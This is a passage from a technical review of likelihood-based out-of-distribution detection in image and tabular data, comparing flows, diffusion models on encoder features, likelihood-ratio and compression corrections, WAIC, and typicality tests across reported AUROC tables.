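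Flows have enough capacity to separate these datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two completely. But a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one outlier dataset did not help with another. A further experiment suggests that flows do learn image content. Kirichenko and colleagues took a model trained on faces, replaced the latent noise for the central 10 × 10 pixels of other images with fresh random noise, and ran the model in reverse. The model filled the gap with faces. It had evidently learned what faces look like, but this had little effect on a likelihood that sums over thousands of pixels.

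### The same flow on learned features

Kirichenko and colleagues next trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet that represents each image with 1,792 features. The table compares the likelihood's AUROC on pixels and on these features.

| Trained on | OOD images | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
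| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

With these features, the reversals disappear. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension cannot be the whole reason. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, though, the AUROC is 0.733, well below the value of about 0.9 for the maximum softmax probability.

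### Järve and colleagues' test against OpenOOD

Järve and colleagues asked whether a stronger density model could close that gap. They took ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark, already trained on labelled ID images, and extracted the 512 features that feed the final layer. They then trained a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, on these features. The model's log-likelihood has the same two terms as that of a continuous flow.

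Järve and colleagues tested the full log-likelihood, the noise term log p(z) alone, and a third score that is not a density. The third score measures how well the diffusion model predicts added noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes, then checks whether one class fits clearly better than the others. They compared these scores with six of the benchmark's best-performing methods that use the same classifier. One of these methods, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), scores an input by the distance from its features to those of nearby training images.

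The table gives AUROCs. Near-OOD sets resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, while far-OOD sets include digits and textures. ImageNet-200 has 200 classes of larger photographs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
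| Noise term only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Class-based diffusion loss | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| k-NN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Best of the six rivals | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.939 |

None of the scores from Järve and colleagues comes first in any column, but on CIFAR-10 the likelihood is competitive. Against SVHN, the full version reaches 0.933, compared with about 0.06 for flows on pixels. The noise term reaches 0.939 on SVHN and 0.946 on textures, second to ViM both times, but only 0.919 on MNIST, eighth of the nine scores. On CIFAR-100, both likelihood scores fall three to five points behind the best competing method. Histograms there show the test images shifted away from the training images, and Järve and colleagues suspect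 overfitting.

On ImageNet-200, the full likelihood performs close to chance on near-OOD inputs, and worse than a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features and takes under a minute to fit. Järve and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, or badly tuned. Conditioning the model on the class made the likelihood slightly worse. The class-based loss performed much better, but it relies on the classifier's own predictions, so its performance cannot count as evidence for the density.

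### Larger encoders

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) had already succeeded with the method on a larger problem, so the number of classes is not what makes it fail. Their ID data were ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes, and their OOD data were four other collections of photographs. Using features from a vision transformer trained with labels, the diffusion likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.952, against 0.925 for k-NN. Giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class as well raised its AUROC to 0.964, just above ViM's 0.962.

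The type of network may explain why the likelihood failed on ResNet-18 features. On features from three other convolutional networks, the likelihood averaged between 0.817 and 0.832, each time 3 to 6 points below k-NN. Ding and colleagues suspect that the cause is the higher dimension of those features, between 2,048 and 2,560. Higher dimension cannot explain the failure on ResNet-18, though, because its features have 512 dimensions, fewer than the transformer's 768.

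Ding and colleagues also trained density models of varying quality on one set of features by changing the number of layers, the learning rate and the training time. Models that fitted held-out ID features better also detected OOD inputs better. They contrast this with work by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who found that a better likelihood can go with worse detection. Ding and colleagues' result is good evidence for the likelihood's defenders, because improving the model should improve detection if the feature space is right. Training also takes only about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which then scores 1,500 feature vectors a second.

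But every encoder has its own gaps. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 features from three encoders: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and a ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood, then that of k-NN on the same encoder's features.

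| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.907 / 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 / 0.978 | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.569 / 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 / 0.970 | 0.770 / 0.775 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

DINOv2 is best at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, but likelihood on its features barely detects corrupted images. Bhuyan attributes this to training that makes the features insensitive to corruption. That can only be part of the reason. k-NN reaches 0.867 on features from the same encoder, so they still contain information about corruption that the density model failed to use.

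Bhuyan's remedy combines the encoders by converting each log-likelihood into the share of held-out ID images that score lower, then using the smallest share, so a low likelihood under one encoder is enough to flag an input. The combination reaches an AUROC of 0.951 on SVHN, 0.942 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on CIFAR-10-C, and no single encoder does as well on all three. However, more tests produce more false alarms. With three independent tests, each can flag only about 1.7% of ID inputs to keep the total at 5%. Consistent with this, dropping the ResNet-50 slightly improved the results on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but it lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10-C to 0.834. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the full combination reached only 0.806 against SVHN.

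In seven of the nine cells k-NN wins, which looks bad for the density but is really bad only for the diffusion model. If the 50th nearest of N training points lies at distance r from x, a ball of that radius holds a share 50/N of the points, and the density at x is roughly 50/N divided by the ball's volume. In d dimensions the volume grows as r^d, so

log p(x) ≈ constant − d log r.

The k-NN density estimate falls as the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor grows, so thresholding that distance is the same as thresholding estimated density in feature space. The success of k-NN detection therefore supports Bishop's rule of flagging low-density inputs, but it also suggests that applying the rule may not require a deep generative model.

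### Does the encoder do the work?

One objection is that these detectors are no longer purely generative. Järve's encoder learned from the labels of the ID data, and Kirichenko's from those of ImageNet. A classifier learns features that separate classes, so the encoder may do much of the detection before the density model is applied.

Ding and colleagues answer the complaint about labels by using encoders trained without them. This matters in fields such as pathology, where labelling requires experts. On DINOv2 features, the likelihood averages 0.932 on the ImageNet-1K benchmark, compared with 0.931 for k-NN and 0.922 for a third label-free method. But these results do not show that the density model contributes much. With MAE, another label-free encoder, the same three methods score between 0.638 and 0.666. Ding and colleagues observe that the choice of encoder matters more than the choice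 of method.

Their experiment on tissue images, which tested tumour detection after training only on healthy tissue, shows the dependence on the encoder even more clearly. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology slides and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. The approach therefore needs an encoder trained on plenty of relevant data, and there may not be one for an unusual sensor.

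*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes an extreme case of detection that relies on the encoder. The method keeps the flow on pixels but adds Gaussian noise to each input before scoring it. The noise is stronger the less the input resembles any ID image, as measured by the features of a pretrained network. Because noise lowers the likelihood, unfamiliar inputs drop in the ranking, and the usual reversals disappear. Detection was about as good when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The score in that version is formally a likelihood, but its only information about the image is the strength of the noise, which is set by the encoder's similarity.

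The objection matters a good deal to the claim that the likelihood itself has been vindicated, though less to someone who only wants a working detector. Better evidence for that claim comes from data that need no encoder.

### Why the reversal is rare in tables

The columns of a table, such as a patient's age or the energy of a particle, usually mean something on their own. On two physics datasets with 15 and 50 features, Kirichenko and colleagues trained on one class and treated the other as OOD. The AUROC ranged from 0.707 to 0.876, with no reversal.

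Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the likelihood on all 47 tables in the ADBench collection. They trained a flow on half of each table's normal rows and scored the other half together with the anomalies. The likelihood's mean AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods, and the next best was 0.836. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465 and eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5.

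Kim and colleagues define a result as counterintuitive when most rival methods beat the likelihood and even the narrowest of those wins exceeds a set margin. No table met this definition, but it is lenient, since a single rival that wins by less than the margin is enough to keep a table from qualifying. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the rivals. No rival won by more than 0.166 on any table, which also leaves little room for a large failure that the definition missed.

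Their explanation starts from a decomposition of the average gap in log-likelihood. For ID data P, OOD data Q and a model p,

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy, which is higher for more varied data. If the model fits well, KL(P ‖ p) is near zero, and the ranking reverses on average when the ID data exceed the OOD data in entropy by more than KL(Q ‖ p). Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the possible size of the reversal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, far fewer than an image has pixel values.

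To test the role of dimension, they compressed images into fewer and fewer statistically independent components and trained a flow on each version. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the datasets swapped, a case where the likelihood works, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Both results moved towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions fell. Low dimension can therefore explain why the tables have no AUROCs near zero, but not why their AUROCs average 0.858.

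Kim and colleagues also point to weaker correlation between features, which fits what Kirichenko and colleagues saw inside RealNVP. A flow cannot raise its likelihood by predicting values from their neighbours if neighbouring columns are unrelated. Kim and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 11 independent directions, or 0.4% of the number of pixel values. For four tables that they list, the estimates are between 39% and 81% of the nominal dimension.

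The decomposition also suggests that the likelihood succeeds on tabular data partly because of the anomalies themselves. Faults, frauds and diseases often scatter more widely than normal cases, which raises H(Q) and helps the likelihood detect them. House numbers, by contrast, vary less than CIFAR-10 images. If that is the main reason, the likelihood should still fail on a table whose anomalies cluster tightly in a dense region.

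More flexible models did not help on tabular data. These results came from NICE, an early flow whose coupling layers only shift their inputs. NICE beat the more flexible RealNVP on every overall measure.

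## The case for correcting the likelihood

Fitting the density to learned features requires an encoder that suits the data. Other methods keep the density on raw inputs and correct the score. They assume that the log-likelihood depends both on properties specific to the training data and on properties shared by all natural signals, such as flat areas and neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The shared properties can dominate the score, so these methods try to subtract their contribution.

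### A ratio of two models

The most direct correction trains a second model p₀, the background model, to capture what is common to many signals. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

and a low value marks an input as OOD. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, justify it by supposing that every input has a background part and a semantic part, which arise independently. The log-likelihood is then the sum of one term for each. If both models fit the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the semantic terms remain.

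A ratio also avoids a weakness of the plain density, which changes with the coordinates used to represent an image. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score does better than the ratio when the OOD inputs follow the background distribution p₀. Choosing a background model therefore amounts to guessing what the OOD data look like.

The Gaussian signal used earlier shows what happens when the guess is wrong. Suppose a coefficient has variance s² in the training data and b² under the background model. If an alteration changes its variance to v, the expected log-likelihood ratio changes by

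½ (s² − v)(1/s² − 1/b²).

Erasing the coefficient (v = 0) raises the ratio by ½(1 − s²/b²). If b is very large, the increase is about half a nat, the same as for the plain likelihood. If b equals s, the coefficient has no effect. Erasing detail lowers the score, as it should, only if b is smaller than s. The ratio can therefore catch smoothed inputs in this setting only if the background model describes smoother signals than the training data.

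### Mutated training data as the background

To recognise DNA from unknown bacteria, Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network on fragments of 250 letters from ten genera discovered before 2011, then tested it against 60 genera discovered after 2016. The likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on GC-content, the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and is little help in identifying a new genus.

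The background model has the same architecture as the main model but is trained on mutated data. Each letter or pixel has a probability μ, usually 0.1 to 0.3, of being replaced by a random value. This breaks up longer patterns while roughly preserving the overall composition. A penalty on large network weights can weaken the background model further.

The ratio raised the AUROC on bacteria to 0.755. With PixelCNN++ models, it raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Maps of each pixel's contribution suggest that the ratio does better because black background pixels, which dominate the likelihood of both clothing and digits, contribute little to it.

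The Gaussian formula would not have predicted this success. Mutation adds variance, so b exceeds s for every coefficient. If b² = s² + n, erasing a coefficient still raises the ratio by ½n/(s² + n), which is close to half a nat for the weakest coefficients. Unlike the Gaussian, image models adapt their predictions to the surrounding pixels. Both models can predict a black pixel from its black neighbours, so large black areas mostly cancel in the ratio.

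Tuning is a bigger concern, because choosing μ and the weight penalty requires some OOD data. For clothing, Ren and colleagues used NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Across nine settings, the AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. They also tried tuning on clothing images with 2% of their pixels mutated, instead of real OOD data. The setting they selected this way scored 0.958 on MNIST digits but 0.414 on NotMNIST letters. So a background model that works for one kind of OOD image can fail on a rather similar kind. The method also requires training a second model, and scoring takes twice as long.

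### File size as the background

Serrà and colleagues replace the second network with an ordinary image compressor. Their score is

S(x) = −ℓ(x) − c(x),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood and c the compressed size, both in bits per dimension, and a high S marks an input as OOD. This too is a likelihood ratio. A file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so the compressor acts as a background model that nobody has to train.

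The table shows an example calculation for one photograph and one house number. The likelihoods are the averages that Serrà and colleagues report for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, but the PNG sizes are invented.

| Image | −ℓ | PNG size c | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (ID) | 2.21 | 5.80 | −3.59 |
| House number (OOD) | 1.19 | 4.00 | −2.81 |

The house number has a higher likelihood than the photograph by 1.02 bits per dimension, so it looks more normal by that measure. But its PNG file is smaller by 1.80 bits per dimension, which more than offsets this. The trained model uses 3.59 fewer bits per dimension than PNG for the photograph and only 2.81 fewer for the house number, so the house number now has the higher OOD score.

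With Glow and FLIF, a more modern compressor, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. Against CelebA it rose from 0.621 to 0.863, and against traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. The score has no parameters to tune, but its performance depends heavily on the compressor. With PNG instead of FLIF, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.787. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

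Some of the smaller gains are doubtful because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the ID examples. With Glow, CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against these training images, instead of the expected 0.5. This overfitting probably inflates the result on CIFAR-100, where the correction raised the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.514, close to the expected value, and the correction raised the CIFAR-100 AUROC only from 0.526 to 0.535. Removing complexity bias helps little when the OOD images are about as complex as the training data.

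The correction also requires a compressor for the kind of data in question. Serrà and colleagues expect suitable compressors to be available for audio and text, but Bomatter and colleagues point out that there may be none for less standard data. For images, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* extends the idea to diffusion models with a "Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio" and reports results comparable to those of the best generative detectors of its time.

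### General images, or a model refitted to each input

A compressor is a crude model of images, and a network trained on a broad collection of images should be a better one. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trains the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images and uses the same ratio as Ren and colleagues.

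They support the choice by examining Glow, a flow that sets aside part of its latent noise at each of three scales, so its log-likelihood splits into three contributions. When they combined the two finer parts of a house number with the coarsest part of a CIFAR-10 photograph and ran the flow in reverse, the coarsest part alone determined what the image showed. Smoother fine-scale features, however, brought higher likelihoods. A model of general images should capture such fine-scale structure about as well as the specific model does, so dividing by the general model's likelihood should remove most of that structure's effect.

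Using this background means assuming that OOD inputs are other ordinary pictures. That is plausible for a photo archive but less so for a faulty sensor, and there may be no comparably broad collection of brain recordings. In one variant, Schirrmeister and colleagues also train the two likelihoods to classify general images as outliers. This effectively trains the detector on OOD examples, so, as noted earlier, it may not transfer to other kinds of OOD input.

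Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, needs no background data. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes the generative model on the one input under test and measures how much the log-likelihood improves:

regret(x) = log p_refitted(x) − log p(x).

A familiar input should gain little because the model already fits it, while an unfamiliar input should gain a lot, even if its likelihood was already high.

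The Gaussian signal shows how this can work. Suppose that refitting may change only the overall contrast. Divide each squared coefficient by its expected variance and let r be the average, which is close to 1 for clean inputs. The best refit multiplies all the variances by r, and the regret is

(D/2)(r − 1 − log r).

The regret is zero at r = 1 and grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction. Halving the contrast of a signal with 3,072 coefficients raises its expected log-likelihood by 1,152 nats, so the plain likelihood score ranks the low-contrast version as far more normal than the original. The regret of the low-contrast version is about 977 nats, compared with an average of half a nat for clean inputs.

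Regret is sensitive to how much the refit can change the model, though. If every coefficient could have its own new variance, even clean inputs would have an average regret of about 1,950 nats, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit any input. The method also requires a separate optimisation for every input, which is slow for a large model.

### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi took a different approach in 2018. They train several copies of a generative model from different random starting points and compute

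WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

where both run over the copies and a low score marks an input as OOD. The name stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. The copies should agree on inputs like their training data and disagree elsewhere, so the variance should pull down the score of an unfamiliar input with a high likelihood.

A small disagreement between the models is enough to reverse the ranking. Under Nalisnick's Glow, the log-likelihood of house numbers is higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images by 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. To cancel that difference, the variance has to be 2,290 higher for house numbers, which requires a standard deviation of about 48 nats, or 0.02 bits per dimension. The correction can therefore depend on slight differences in training. It also depends on the unit, because the score subtracts a variance from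 a mean, and switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

This sensitivity may be one reason why results differ so much. According to figures that Serrà and colleagues collected, the original work reported an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A year later, Ren and colleagues got 0.146 on the same pair with five PixelCNN++ models. On bacteria they got 0.628, almost the same as with the plain likelihood.

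Bomatter and colleagues tried again in 2026 with five flow-matching models and obtained an AUROC of 0.332. On the five other pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, it lay between 0.449 and 0.745. The variance alone did not separate the datasets, since its distribution for SVHN largely overlapped with that for CIFAR-10. They suspect that flow-matching models give much more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work. If so, WAIC is less useful for models with more stable likelihoods. However, Ren's result suggests that the problem is not confined to flow matching. WAIC also requires a lot of computation. Bomatter and colleagues put the four extra models and their evaluation at 400 hours of computing time, on top of about 100 for the main experiments.

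### Density and dimension

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues proposed pairing the likelihood with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension, which is low for images with little detail. They reasoned that even a very dense region holds almost no probability if it is thin in enough directions.

To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose the model's distribution around a smooth image is a hundredth of its usual width in some directions. Each such direction reduces the log of the volume by log 100, or 4.6 nats. About 500 of these directions, out of 3,072, would cancel the 2,290-nat lead that house numbers have under Glow. The combined score therefore flags inputs with high likelihood and low dimension.

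Unlike file size, the dimension comes from the generative model itself, so this method needs no compressor. The method assumes the OOD inputs with high likelihoods lie in thin regions, which fits blurred and flat images well. But estimating the dimension in a flow requires the full matrix of partial derivatives, which has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Bomatter and colleagues judge this feasible for an architecture like Glow but prohibitive for modern flow-matching models, and they left the method out of their comparison.

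### Noise in proportion to unfamiliarity

The entropy-based method of Kim and Yoon, which adds more noise to less familiar inputs, changes the input instead of the score. It grew out of the decomposition in the previous section, in which the ranking can reverse when the ID data have more entropy than the OOD data. If Q is the OOD distribution and noise of standard deviation σ turns it into Q′, then

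E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q′[log p(x)] ≥ (D/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p).

The right-hand side grows with σ, so adding enough noise to the OOD inputs must restore the correct order on average. In practice, very little noise is needed. When Kim and Yoon added noise only to the house-number images, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels.

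In practice, inputs are not labelled as OOD or in-distribution, so the noise depends on λ, the highest cosine similarity between a pretrained encoder's features for the input and for any training image. The noise has standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where Kim and Yoon set α to 0.4 or 0.3 depending on the flow. With ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual layers, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

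But λ alone scored 0.995 and did at least as well as the full method on nine of ten dataset pairs. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim to surpass it. To show that the likelihood can still contribute, they replaced λ with random values that separated ID from OOD inputs only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Adding noise according to these values and then computing the likelihood raised the AUROC to between 0.785 and 0.819. However, the test used a model trained on SVHN, whose plain likelihood already scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs. With random values standing in for a poor encoder's similarities, the correction therefore made detection much worse than using the likelihood alone.

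### How the corrections fare on other pairs

Most of these methods were designed with the reversal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in mind, so other dataset pairs are a better test. Two 2026 comparisons cover the same six pairs. Bomatter and colleagues applied Serrà's correction to flow-matching models, and Kim and Yoon applied Serrà's correction and Ren's ratio to ResFlow and Glow. Both teams measured file size with PNG. The table gives the AUROCs, with Bomatter's plain likelihood for comparison.

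| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood, flow matching | File size, flow matching | File size, ResFlow | File size, Glow | Ratio, ResFlow | Ratio, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.794 | 0.872 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.625 | 0.557 | 0.702 | 0.733 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.964 | 0.108 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.998 | 0.616 | 0.996 | 0.155 |
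| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.574 | 0.756 | 0.183 | 0.515 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.800 | 0.974 | 0.446 | 0.855 |

On the first pair, every correction works reasonably well. On the others, the results depend on the model as much as on the correction.

For flow matching, subtracting the file size worsens detection whenever the OOD images are more complex than the training data. CIFAR-10 photographs generally make larger PNG files than faces or house numbers do, so the correction lowers their OOD scores more. With a model trained on faces, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 drops from 0.728 to 0.224. The score subtracts file size at full weight, but one bit of PNG size doesn't necessarily correspond to one bit of the model's likelihood. If the datasets differ more in file size than in likelihood, the correction is too large.

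The correction lowers the AUROC for faces against house numbers from 0.179 to 0.077. This is harder to explain, because house numbers are the simpler images here and the correction should help. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the gap between the two datasets' means grew from 1.3 to 2.0 standard deviations in the wrong direction. Correcting for file size may have removed variation within each dataset without closing the gap between them, which would make the reversed ranking more consistent.

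The correction does not always fail this way. Kim and Yoon used the same datasets and compressor and obtained 0.800 with ResFlow and 0.974 with Glow. The two studies differ in their models and training, and perhaps in how they shrank the face images, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

Ren's ratio is just as erratic. With Glow trained on SVHN, likelihood detects CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, scoring 0.992, but the ratio reverses the ranking and scores 0.108. This contradicts the Gaussian formula, which predicts that the ratio should still flag added detail when the background is noisier, as it does with ResFlow. Kim and Yoon fixed the mutation rate at 0.2 for all pairs. Tuning it might have avoided some of these failures, but tuning requires examples of the OOD data.

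A correction for complexity is easiest to defend when the user knows whether the OOD data will be simpler or more complex than the training data. An engineer who mainly expects blurred or blank images has good reason to use one. Otherwise, the correction may fix the dataset pairs that the plain likelihood ranks in the wrong order but worsen results on pairs it already ranks correctly.

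## The case for testing typicality

A typicality test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, so unlike a complexity correction, it does not require the user to know whether OOD inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data. When Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the test in 2019, they conjectured that the reversals come from a flaw in Bishop's rule. ID inputs should lie where the model puts most of its probability, which need not be where the density is highest. Two observations support this conjecture. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures resembling house numbers, even though it assigns them high likelihoods. A model trained on FashionMNIST gives an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generates one.

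### Why the mode is never sampled

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but its probability is about 10^−222. Actual sequences almost always contain around 600 heads. Each of these is less likely than the all-heads sequence, but there are so many that together they have nearly all the probability.

The typical set makes this idea precise. Let H be the entropy of a distribution p, which is the average of −log p(x) over its own draws. A sequence of N independent draws is typical, to within a small tolerance ε, if

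| −(1/N) Σₙ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε.

By the law of large numbers, the average converges to H as N grows, so for large enough N the typical set has probability above 1 − ε. The documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, informally describes the typical set as the central band of log-density where almost all random draws fall.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions,

−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + ½‖x‖².

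With d = 3,072, the first term is about 2,823 nats. The second term is zero at the mode, x = 0, so the negative log-likelihood there is also about 2,823 nats. For a random draw, ‖x‖² averages d, so the second term adds 1,536 nats on average and the entropy is about 4,359 nats. The standard deviation is about 39 nats, as before, so the mode's negative log-likelihood is about 39 standard deviations below the average.

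Draws from a standard Gaussian in d = 3072 dimensions almost never land near the mode, where the density is highest, because that region has so little volume. At distance r from the mode, the density falls as exp(−r²/2), but the surface area grows as r^(d−1). Their product peaks near r = √d ≈ 55.4, and about 99.5% of draws lie within 2 of that distance. The probability that a draw lies less than half that far from the mode is below e^(−977).

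The theorem requires a long sequence of draws, but in this example a single draw is enough because its log-density is already a sum of 3,072 independent terms, one per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues use this argument to extend the definition to single inputs. The argument depends on the terms being independent, or nearly so, which is doubtful for the pixels of a photograph.

### How the test works

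The user first estimates the entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. If the estimate is Ĥ, the test statistic for a batch of M new inputs is

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |.

Next, the user estimates how large ε̂ becomes by chance with a bootstrap, drawing K batches of size M, with replacement, from a held-out set of ID inputs and computing ε̂ for each. The 99th percentile of the K values becomes the threshold, and the test flags any new batch whose ε̂ exceeds it. The user sets the threshold before deployment, so the only substantial computation afterwards is evaluating the likelihoods of the new inputs.

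Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images and K = 50, and found that a larger K made little difference. The threshold is fairly coarse, since the 99th percentile of 50 values lies between the two largest. Even so, the test flagged at most 5% of ID batches in their main experiments.

Strictly, the model's entropy is an average over its own samples, not over the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried using samples, which was usually no better than using training data and sometimes much worse. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the sample-based version flagged no batches of NotMNIST letters even at M = 25, while the version based on training data flagged all of them. They attribute this mostly to the likelihoods of generated samples being more spread out. The average over training data equals the model's entropy only if the model is perfect. In practice, the test compares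 the average likelihood of new inputs with that of the training data, and it depends less on the model's typical set than the theory suggests.

Setting M = 1 gives the typicality score for a single input, |−log p(x) − Ĥ|.

### Results by batch size

The table gives the percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged. The last column is for the annulus method, a related test that requires a flow.

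| Model and training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | Annulus, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 | 57 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
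| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 | – |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 | – |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 | – |

With ten images, the test solves the best-known reversals. It no longer accepts house numbers as CIFAR-10 images or digits as clothing, except for a few batches under the VAE. It is much weaker with two images, and the size of the improvement shows how much the scores of single images vary. Under Glow, house numbers average about one bit per dimension less than CIFAR-10 images. Since the test flags 42% of house-number pairs, the threshold for pairs must also be close to one bit. If the scores are roughly normal, those of single CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.55 bits per dimension, or 1,200 nats, which is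 thirty times that of the Gaussian. The threshold would then fall from about 1.4 bits for a single image, well above the one-bit gap, to about 0.45 bits for ten.

A batch test also assumes that every input in a batch comes from the same source. If one image in ten is a house number, the average moves by only 0.1 bits, and the batch will probably pass. The test is therefore better suited to monitoring a camera or a laboratory than to screening individual images. Nalisnick and colleagues add that a test for safety-critical uses should instead presume that inputs are OOD until shown otherwise, and that such a test would need auxiliary data.

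An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods performed almost as well, flagging 44% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten. The similar results are unsurprising because both tests compare averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, did better on the hardest pair of natural-image datasets, flagging 89% of CIFAR-10 batches of 25 under the ImageNet model.

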